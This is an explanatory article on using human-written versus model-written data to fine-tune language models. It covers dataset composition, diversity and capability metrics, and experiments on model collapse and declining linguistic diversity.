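# Natural and synthetic data in fine-tuning language models: over-specialisation, response diversity and general capability

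## What natural and synthetic fine-tuning data are

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation or do a particular job well, which requires examples of good answers. People wrote most of the early examples. Since about 2022, developers have increasingly used language models to write them, because a model produces an answer in seconds, often for a cent or two. Text written by people is called natural or human data, and text written wholly or partly by a language model is called synthetic data. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, a fine-tuned model loses as the synthetic share of its training set grows.

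### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

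Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same kind of training to a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a response. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the response. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

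Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their mean, 1.39. The perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If training raises all three probabilities to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

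This formula doesn't measure whether the response is true or useful. SFT trains the model to imitate responses, so it learns to reproduce a wrong answer in the same way as a right one.

Developers usually compute the loss only on the response, though they can also include the prompt, as *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains. Wang and colleagues set the weight of the prompt to zero. *TrajLong* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, computes the loss on the assistant's reasoning, replies and tool calls and excludes everything from the user or the tools. The prompts still determine which situations the model learns to handle, but the model learns to imitate the wording of the responses, so who or what wrote the responses affects it more directly.

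### Who writes the prompt and who writes the answer

A person or a model can write each half of an example, the prompt and the response, so several kinds of data fall between fully human and fully synthetic.

In datasets such as Dolly, people write both the prompts and the responses. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes Dolly as a collection of 15,000 pairs from the company Databricks. LIMA is smaller and more selective. According to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), its roughly 1,000 pairs come from sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, apart from some that its makers wrote by hand.

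Much more often now, people write the prompts and a model answers them. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) took 453,889 human instructions from a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, discarded the chatbots' replies, and had two newer models write new ones. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. They can be the same model. Text sampled from the current version of the student is called on-policy data. There can also be several teachers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared a set of answers from one model with a set in which four sources, including the student, each answered a quarter of the prompts.

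Labels for this kind of data are unreliable. *HSS-Synth* (2026) classifies WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, as human-crafted data, although people wrote only the users' messages.

A model can also reword an answer that a person wrote, keeping the content but changing the phrasing. The result counts as synthetic because the model wrote part of the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a model to rewrite each pretraining document as a full article in the style of Wikipedia. The same method works on fine-tuning answers.

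In the most fully synthetic data, models write both sides of the conversation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training recipe for reasoning models, includes about 700,000 conversations in which one copy of a model played the user and another the assistant. Even data like this usually starts from some human material. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the documentation of a family of open models, describes 565,699 dialogues in which one model plays both a struggling student and a teacher who gives hints. About two thirds of the questions come from a public database of chemical reactions.

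### Self-Instruct

The method that made fully synthetic sets popular began with a pool of 175 tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand with their labmates. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, they had it write the label before the input, because otherwise the inputs leaned towards one label. For example, when asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, the model mostly wrote correct ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below a set threshold.

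The loop ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the outputs to be correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotation. Most of the gain probably came from learning the format of instruction and answer, which a model can learn even from partly wrong answers.

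Alpaca followed with 52,000 pairs generated by a stronger OpenAI model. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) places Alpaca and the later Magpie datasets in the same line of work.

### How common synthetic responses are

Models wrote most of the responses in the large post-training sets (those used after pretraining, including for SFT) that developers documented openly in 2025 and 2026. The reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually well-documented open model, trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples. Many of the prompts came from people, but nearly all the responses came from models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or from earlier synthetic sets. The non-reasoning version used 2.15 million examples, and about 9% of them came from the three sources most likely to have kept human answers.

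Other recipes are similar. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* has millions of chat examples with model answers and keeps 300,000 short annotated answers from its source data. The K2 developers' earlier SFT set contains 9.5 million conversations, most of them answered by a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. *Grove MoE* (2025) started with one to two million human-annotated and open-source examples and expanded them substantially with synthetic prompts and answers. The practice dates back to at least 2024, when *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* reported that over 98% of its fine-tuning data was synthetic, with about 20,000 human-annotated examples used in the whole process.

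There are exceptions, such as a version of Lucie-7B that its developers tuned on human data. The count also covers only developers who publish their instruction data. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) lists open-weight models, including Mixtral, whose developers released the model but not that data.

### What the share is a share of

The synthetic share of a dataset means little unless the unit is stated. If people write 1,000 prompts and answer 500 of them in 80 words each, and a model answers the other 500 in 240 words each, the model has written 50% of the responses but 75% of the words in them.

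| Unit | Human | Model | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples (by author of the answer) | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Words in the answers | 40,000 | 120,000 | 75% |
| Prompts | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Which figure best describes the training depends on how the software averages the loss. Let two answers have *n*₁ and *n*₂ tokens and total losses *l*₁ and *l*₂. One method computes (*l*₁ + *l*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), which gives every token equal weight, so a 240-word answer counts about three times as much as an 80-word one. Another averages within each answer first, (*l*₁/*n*₁ + *l*₂/*n*₂)/2, so the two answers count equally. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, traced a puzzling performance gap largely to this difference between training setups. It adopted equal weight per token, which generally worked better in its experiments. With that weighting, the set in the table is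 roughly 75% synthetic for the purposes of the loss.

Model-written text can be longer or shorter than the text it is compared with. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that synthetic questions and answers were longer than human ones on all their question-answering datasets. Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, asked a model for clinical notes similar in length to real ones, but the model's notes had a median of 36 words and the real notes 57. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared two SFT sets of about 930,000 examples each; the original had 1.3 billion tokens and the set extracted from a model had 850 million.

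The synthetic share of a dataset can be much smaller when measured by spending than by number of examples. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human-annotated example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. At one cent per synthetic example, a developer who spends 99% of a budget on human data and 1% on synthetic data gets about 1.3 synthetic examples for each human one, so 57% of the examples are synthetic.

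### Replacing human data and adding to it

Experiments vary the share of synthetic data in two ways. Replacement experiments keep the size of the dataset fixed and replace human examples with synthetic ones. Addition experiments keep every human example and add synthetic ones. If the original set has 1,000 human examples, replacement produces a 90% synthetic set with 100 human and 900 synthetic examples, while addition produces one with 1,000 human and 9,000 synthetic examples. Papers describe both as "90% synthetic", but a bad result from replacement is poor evidence that addition would also do badly.

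Brundage used the same pool of synthetic notes in two experiments, one replacing real notes and the other adding to them. The task was to find names and other identifying details in veterinary records, and the main measure was leakage, the fraction of documents in which the model missed at least one such detail. Leakage rose steadily as synthetic notes replaced real ones, but fell from 6.32% to 4.02% when Brundage added up to 10,382 synthetic notes to a fixed set of 1,249 real ones.

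A bigger training set also means more training steps, which may account for some of the gain. When Brundage held the number of steps constant, a moderate synthetic mix did about as well as repeating the real notes. The designs are surely confused in work on chat models too, though the numbers may not carry over, because these were small models that label words in a text and do not write answers.

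In their main experiment, Ashok and May replaced human examples with synthetic ones in fixed-size training sets for fact-checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only slightly on most datasets, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a noisy synthetic instruction set gave results comparable to those of a human-curated set of the same size.

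*Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2023) kept 1% of a human dataset and added increasing amounts of synthetic text. Performance on one task kept improving until the synthetic part reached 30% of the original dataset's size, while on another the gains flattened and then slightly reversed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on a large human instruction dataset and 51.6 when the Self-Instruct data was included as well.

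Banerjee and colleagues fix the budget instead, so the number of examples changes along with their source. This comparison is useful for deciding which data to buy, but it cannot show whether one synthetic example is as useful for training as one human example.

### One round and many

In most fine-tuning, a teacher writes a set of answers and a student trains on them once. Self-Instruct also fits this pattern, because it used a loop only to enlarge the pool of tasks, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 once on the finished set. In repeated self-training, by contrast, each model trains on the previous model's outputs, so errors and loss of diversity can build up over generations. This degradation is known as model collapse.

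The term "model collapse" is also used loosely. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) fine-tuned a small model on a million of its own outputs, and trained a second model of similar starting accuracy on the same outputs. The second model did better under every method of selecting the outputs. The paper calls the first model's poor result model collapse, though it came from a single round of generation and training. The result is a reason for caution about training a model on data it generated itself, but it does not measure what happens over generations.

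### The trade-off

Synthetic data is attractive mainly because it is cheap, but its quality is lower, at least per example. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites a test on labelling the sentiment of film reviews, in which 3,000 human-labelled sentences cost $221 to $300 and gave a classifier 88% accuracy. GPT-3 could produce 3,000 sentences for about $14, but a classifier trained on 6,000 of them reached only 76%. Stronger models for generating data have since become available, and a developer can often make up for weaker examples by buying many more.

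The larger worry is over-specialisation, in which a model improves on the target task but gets worse in other ways. It may lose general capability, meaning performance on tasks outside the aim of the fine-tuning, or output diversity, so that its answers become more alike. Human-annotated data can also do this kind of damage. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on pairs of summaries in which people had picked the better one, though not necessarily written it. The model's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover. They suggest that a small set can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

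The evidence on this trade-off can be read in three ways. One view is that human writing contains variety and rare detail that model-written text has less of, so developers should keep some human writing in the training data. Another is that model-written answers change the student less than human answers do, especially when they are close to what the student would already produce, and so better protect its general capability. The third is that who wrote the data matters little in itself, and that developers should focus on using varied prompts and teachers and on checking the answers.

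## How lost diversity and lost general capability are measured

Researchers measure lost diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt before and after fine-tuning and comparing how much the answers differ. To check for lost general capability, they test both versions of the model on tasks that the fine-tuning did not target. The choice of diversity measure matters a lot, because the same model can become more varied by one measure and less varied by another.

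### Differences in wording

BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates a text by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a reference text. Self-BLEU compares each of *N* outputs with all the others and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(o_i,\ \text{all other outputs})$$

A high value means that the outputs share many phrases, so lower values mean more diversity. The value tends to rise with the number of outputs, because each output has more text to overlap with. Values are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

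Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) takes the number of different sequences of *n* tokens and divides it by the number one would expect by chance. If the outputs contain *T* sequences in total, *U* of them different, and the vocabulary has *V* entries, then:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

The denominator of EAD is the expected number of different results in *T* random draws from *V* possibilities. Six throws of a die, for example, show about four different faces on average. The adjustment is meant to stop long outputs from looking repetitive just because they are long, but it only partly works, since real text repeats common words far more often than random draws would. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 3,200 tokens of output, the denominator is about 3,150, so EAD is almost the same as the plain proportion of different tokens.

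Neither measure can detect a paraphrase, so "The shop closes at six" and "Doors shut at 6 p.m." count as diverse although they give the same information.

### Differences in meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For *K* outputs with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*_K, the mean cosine distance is:

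$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A value near 0 means that the model keeps giving much the same answer. However, an average over pairs does not show how the answers group together.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns the same cosines into an effective number of distinct outputs. One puts the cosines of all pairs in a *K* × *K* matrix, divides every entry by *K*, and finds the eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1 and describe how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy, taking 0 log 0 as 0:

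$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

If four outputs are identical, every entry of the matrix is 1/4. One eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If the outputs instead form two pairs, identical within each pair and unrelated across pairs, two eigenvalues are 1/2 and the other two are 0, so the entropy is log 2 and the score is 2.

| Four outputs | Mean cosine distance | Vendi Score |
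|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2 |
| All different but loosely related (every cosine 1/3) | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

The two sets with a mean distance of 0.67 are clearly not equally varied, and the Vendi Score gives them different values. But the score cannot exceed the number of samples, so a score from 16 outputs is not comparable with one from 100. It also depends on the quality of the embeddings. A sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings, so a model that argues both sides of a question may look repetitive. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a study of 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out that agreement between the two measures does not independently confirm a result, because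 both are calculated from the same cosine similarities.

An inference classifier can detect disagreement by estimating the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average the result over both orders of the pair, and define diversity as 1 minus the mean over all pairs. If each of two answers implies the other with probability 0.1 and contradicts it with probability 0.7, their diversity is 1.6. A score near 0 means the answers all imply one another, 1 means they are unrelated, and above 1 means they contradict one another more than they imply one another.

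Because these classifiers were trained on single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare answers sentence by sentence, in order. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated. A high score is also ambiguous. On questions about contested values, one fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 scored above 1, and they could not tell whether its answers expressed several viewpoints or were just incoherent.

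Semantic entropy uses the same kind of classifier to sort answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If a fraction *p*_c of the answers falls in group *c*, the semantic entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c\log p_c$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, naming Paris in eight answers and Lyon in two, each time in different words. When the answers are grouped by meaning, their entropy is 0.50 nats. If all ten named Paris, it would be 0, however differently they were worded. This measure works well for short factual answers but is less useful for stories, where nearly every answer forms its own group and the entropy is close to its maximum whatever the model does. It also ignores how much the groups differ in meaning.

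### Perplexity on human text

Researchers can also test for narrowing without sampling from the model. They compute its perplexity on held-out human text before and after fine-tuning. A rise means the model now assigns lower probability to human-written text.

The result is an average, so a gain on common expressions can hide a loss on rare ones. It also depends on both style and ability. A model that has learned to answer in bullet points will give flowing prose a lower probability, even if it can still write good prose on request. The figures are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens.

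*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity to measure how unlikely the training answers are under the student model before it trains on them. This measurement describes the data rather than what the student has lost.

### Target improvement and backward transfer

For general capability, Wu and colleagues use two relative changes. Let *a* be a model's score on a test. Target improvement (TI) is the change on the target task, and backward transfer (BWT) is the average change on *m* other tasks:

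$$\text{TI} = \frac{a_{\text{target}}^{\text{after}}-a_{\text{target}}^{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{target}}^{\text{before}}}
\qquad
\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a_i^{\text{after}}-a_i^{\text{before}}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}$$

If the target score rises from 30 to 36, target improvement is +20%. If scores on two other tasks fall from 80 to 72 and from 75 to 72, the changes are −10% and −4%, and backward transfer is their average, −7%. A gain on the target with clearly negative backward transfer is the usual sign of over-specialisation.

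Relative changes give a lot of weight to tasks on which the model was already weak. A fall from 10 to 8 counts as much as a fall from 80 to 64, although the first may be noise. Relative changes can also understate losses on multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model that drops from 50% to 37.5% has lost half of its advantage over guessing, but its relative loss is only 25%.

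The average also hides losses on some tasks when gains on others offset them, and it covers only the tasks chosen for it. The main experiments of Wu and colleagues, which compare human answers with model-written ones, use maths, programming, database queries and science questions, all of which have checkable answers. If the model became worse at conversation or fiction, these tests would probably not show it.

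### pass@k

Tests with checkable answers can also show narrowing if the model makes several attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Given *n* attempts at a problem, of which *c* are correct, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Researchers then average the result over all problems.

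Two models can score the same on a single-attempt test but differently when they get several attempts. Suppose that model A solves each problem in 4 of 16 attempts, while model B always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%. If four of model A's 16 attempts at a problem are drawn at random, the probability that all four are wrong is 495/1,820, or 27.2%, so its pass@4 is 72.8%. Model B's pass@4 is still 25%, because it gets the same result on a problem every time.

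Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they are given. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 87.7% on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for the non-reasoning version. With 16 attempts, the reasoning version scored 95.7% and the non-reasoning version 98.2%.

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, not how many different solutions it finds. Sixteen copies of one correct program score the same as sixteen different correct programs. Lucky guesses also raise the score when there are many attempts and few possible answers.

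### How the measurements can mislead

Length affects most of these measures. Long answers repeat more words, and two long answers on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings because they share much of their content. But Karouzos and colleagues found no consistent relation between length and diversity across their 15 tasks. Answers to the maths problems in GSM8K and the factual questions in TruthfulQA both averaged about 140 words, but their mean cosine distances were 0.13 and 0.26 respectively. This comparison is between tasks, so it does not rule out an effect of length when two models answer the same prompts. Comparing answers of similar length is safer.

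Sampling temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.6 changes them to about 91% and 9%. Comparing one model at 1 with another at 0.6 can therefore produce a difference unrelated to training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6 and checked how this affected the original model, whose developers recommend 1. Its mean cosine distance was 11% lower on average at 0.6 than at 1, and 32% lower on one programming task. They also changed a second setting, which cuts off improbable tokens, so temperature alone may have a larger or smaller effect. Fine-tuning reduced diversity by much more than the change in settings did.

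A model that makes many different mistakes can also score as diverse. On HumanEval, the original Olmo 3 had a mean cosine distance of 0.41 across all its programs but only 0.12 across those that passed the tests. Most of the variety was in the failures, and losing it does little harm. Measuring diversity among correct answers only avoids this problem, but it requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so a weak model is measured mostly on the easier problems and a strong one on nearly all of them.

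Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. In stories written by the Olmo 3 models, EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.80 in the final reasoning model. Mean cosine distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that training had made the stories much more diverse.

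Comparisons with human text can also penalise synthetic data for its style. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, measured how well synthetic maths sets covered the kinds of problem in GSM8K, a human-written set. They had models rewrite every GSM8K problem once and used the rewritten set as the reference, so that differences in phrasing wouldn't be mixed with differences between the problems. This is fair to synthetic sets from the same models, but it would put a human-written set at a disadvantage. Tests that score an answer by its word overlap with a human reference are still biased against synthetic text, since a correct answer in a typical model's style may score lower than one phrased like the reference.

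### Whether a dataset's diversity predicts the model's performance

Researchers also apply diversity measures to training sets to try to predict which set will produce the better model. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 sets of 10,000 examples from the same pool, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each, and compared the models' scores with 11 existing diversity measures. Vocabulary measures barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. The sum of the distances between all pairs of examples did not reveal duplicates, because distant pairs dominated the total.

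Their own measure, NovelSum, gives more weight to an example's near neighbours. The contribution of example *i* is:

$$v_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1}{r_{ij}}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma_j^{\beta}\,d_{ij}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings, and *r* is 1 for the nearest neighbour, 2 for the next, and so on. The factor σ is larger in crowded regions such as maths and code, where similar-looking examples can still teach different things. α and β set the strength of the two adjustments. NovelSum correlated with performance at 0.97. This probably overstates how good it is, because Yang and colleagues designed it after studying where older measures failed on these same sets, although it also did well with a second model.

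In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues found that average response length best predicted performance across their sets of 10,000 examples, with a correlation of 0.73. The entropy of the response tokens, which is high when a set uses many tokens fairly evenly, had a correlation of 0.58. The mean distance between response embeddings had a correlation of −0.44, so sets with more varied meanings did worse. Sets whose instructions overlapped more, as measured by Self-BLEU, did better. When Li and colleagues held responses to about 500 tokens, performance still rose with the variety of tokens, so length was not the whole explanation.

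One reason for such conflicts may be that embeddings capture the wrong kind of variety. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes using gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, so two examples with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways. The paper computes each example's gradient with a small model, scales the gradients to equal length, and takes their Vendi Score. It calls this measure G-Vendi. *Spokes* (2026) uses G-Vendi to choose pretraining data.

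Across over 300 training runs, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks in maths and in judging whether one sentence implies another. The Vendi Score of embeddings correlated less strongly, at 0.75 for maths and 0.84 for judging implication. On tests resembling the training data, performance depended less on diversity and more on the size of the training set.

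Jung and colleagues also built two kinds of maths set to distinguish between the measures. One came from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of people that vary a problem's setting), the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. At 10,000 training examples, the set with more seed problems gave an average score of 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, against 38.2 for the set with more personas. G-Vendi ranked the two sets correctly, but the embedding version reversed them. Problems about a baker and an astronaut have different embeddings even if the calculation is the same.

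Models wrote the responses in all three studies. A developer can therefore use the results to choose between synthetic datasets, but they don't show that a higher diversity score makes a human-written dataset better than a synthetic one.

The GSM8K experiment, from July 2026, includes a human-written set. Wang, Manole and colleagues made seven synthetic sets, each about the size of the original training set of some 7,400 problems. They used between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems as seeds. The narrowest set consisted of about seven problems with 999 rewrites each, and the broadest had nine rewrites of each seed. GPT-4.1 wrote the new problems and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

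They scored each set against the rewritten reference in two ways. Fidelity is high if every text in the set is close to some text in the reference. Diversity is high if the set also covers the whole reference in the right proportions. Let *N* be the average distance from a text in the set to its nearest reference text, and *W* the smallest average distance that allows the set to be matched to the entire reference. With κ as the average distance between two random reference texts:

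$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}\qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

Suppose the reference has two texts 10 units apart and the set has two copies of the first. *N* is 0, so fidelity is a perfect 1. To match the whole reference, one copy must move 10 units, so *W* is 5. Since κ is also 5, diversity is only 0.37.

After Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on each of the seven sets, its accuracy on the GSM8K test had a correlation of 0.973 with the set's diversity. Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Seven sets is a small sample, and diversity and accuracy both rose with the number of seeds, so counting the seeds might have predicted accuracy about as well. The diversity measure would be more useful for a set whose origin is unknown.

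A model trained on the rewritten reference, which used every original problem as a seed, was more accurate than one trained on the human-written original. The result also held for a model with three billion parameters. This suggests that synthetic data need not be worse than human data if its seeds are varied enough. But GPT-5.2 had also replaced the human solutions, and its step-by-step explanations may have been easier to learn from.

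## The case for keeping human-written data in the mix

The main argument for keeping some human-written data is that a language model's output usually contains less rare content than the human text it learned from. A student model trained on this output learns a narrower range of wording, facts and opinions, and a fully synthetic training set contains nothing to correct this. The teacher model's answers may also share a format, which the student copies along with the content.

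The loss of rare cases can be hard to notice, because most tests consist mainly of common ones, but it can still be serious for the people it affects. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that improbable events are often relevant to marginalised groups and are also vital for understanding complex systems.

### How rare content disappears

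Rare content can disappear because a training set is finite. Suppose a fact or a turn of phrase appears in one text in 1,000. A set of 1,000 independent samples misses it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. This is also true of human-written sets, but synthetic data adds another draw, because the teacher learns from one sample and the student learns from a sample of the teacher's output. If each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training set, and each set has 1,000 texts, the chance that the item has vanished is 53% after the second draw and 63% after the third. Once the item has vanished, it can never return, because a model that gives it zero probability never generates it.

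Real language models are less likely to lose information this way. They give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and a student model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so it does not forget a fact just because the fine-tuning set leaves it out. Larger sets also help, since a single draw of 10,000 samples has less than a 0.01% chance of missing the item.

Larger sets do not help against sharpened sampling, in which a developer generates text with settings that favour probable tokens. The most common such setting is a low temperature. At temperature τ, a probability *p* becomes:

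$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Take a question with three possible answers and a teacher sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If the student copies the teacher's output exactly and is itself sampled at 0.7, the rarest answer becomes rarer twice:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher's output, which the student learns | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
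| Student's output | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Output of the fifth model in such a chain | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if each model learns its data almost perfectly and generates at a low temperature, a single output eventually dominates the dataset.

This sharpening improves the data if answer C is a mistake, but the student loses something useful if C is a minority opinion or a rare but correct diagnosis. The case for human data is therefore stronger for open-ended writing and contested questions than for arithmetic.

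### The first experiments on language models

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses information about rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. They cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

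Fine-tuning on human-written text reduced the model's perplexity on wikitext2 from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In another version of the experiment, each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, and performance got only slightly worse. That version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human-written text may not account for all of the improvement over training only on generated text.

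The later models produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Much of the output was repetitive, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but perplexity then doubled.

Sharpening probably explains a good part of these results. The experiments generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and discards the rest. Ordinary random sampling would have preserved more variety. The paper also describes two sources of error that would remain even with unlimited samples: a model too simple to represent the data and an imperfect training procedure. Both are likely to be worse in a model as small as OPT-125M, which no developer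 would choose as a teacher today.

### Which kinds of diversity fell

Perplexity measures diversity only indirectly. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured it directly over six rounds of fine-tuning. They used OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, on three tasks: summarising news, completing the abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from short prompts. They trained Model 1 on human text. For each later model, they started again from the original OPT-350M and trained it only on the previous model's output.

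They measured variety in wording partly by the percentage of three-word sequences that were distinct. For sentence structure, they turned sentences into trees of grammatical relations and computed the average distance between trees. For meaning, they used the average cosine distance between sentence embeddings. Higher values mean more diversity.

| | Human text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
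| Wording: news | 81.1 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| Wording: abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 29.5 |
| Wording: stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 38.6 |
| Structure: news | 3.17 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 0.82 |
| Structure: abstracts | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| Structure: stories | 4.84 | 4.23 | 3.41 | 1.96 |
| Meaning: news | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Meaning: abstracts | 40.4 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
| Meaning: stories | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

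Variety in wording fell on every task, while variety in meaning hardly changed. Variety in structure fell by about half between Model 1 and Model 6 for news and stories, but not for abstracts, which got worse in another way. Many human abstracts end with a link to code or data, and after a few rounds the models were adding one link after another.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines most on creative tasks. This is true of structure and of the gap in wording between human and model text, but from Model 1 to Model 6, variety in wording fell by 13% for stories, compared with 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. Different sampling settings also make the tasks hard to compare. For news, the temperature was 0.3 and the model could choose only among the top tokens that together made up 10% of the probability, which usually means a single token. For stories, the temperature was 0.7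 and the limit was 90%.

For stories, more than four fifths of the total loss of variety in wording had already happened in Model 1, which was trained only on human text. That part of the loss must come from the model, the fine-tuning or the sampling rather than from synthetic training data.

This probably also explains why fresh human data helped so little. In a further experiment on stories, Guo and colleagues added human stories that no earlier model had seen to each round's training set, so that about one example in five was human. Diversity declined only slightly less than before. If a model trained entirely on human stories already writes much less varied text than people do, a model trained on one fifth human stories and four fifths output from the previous model is unlikely to do better.

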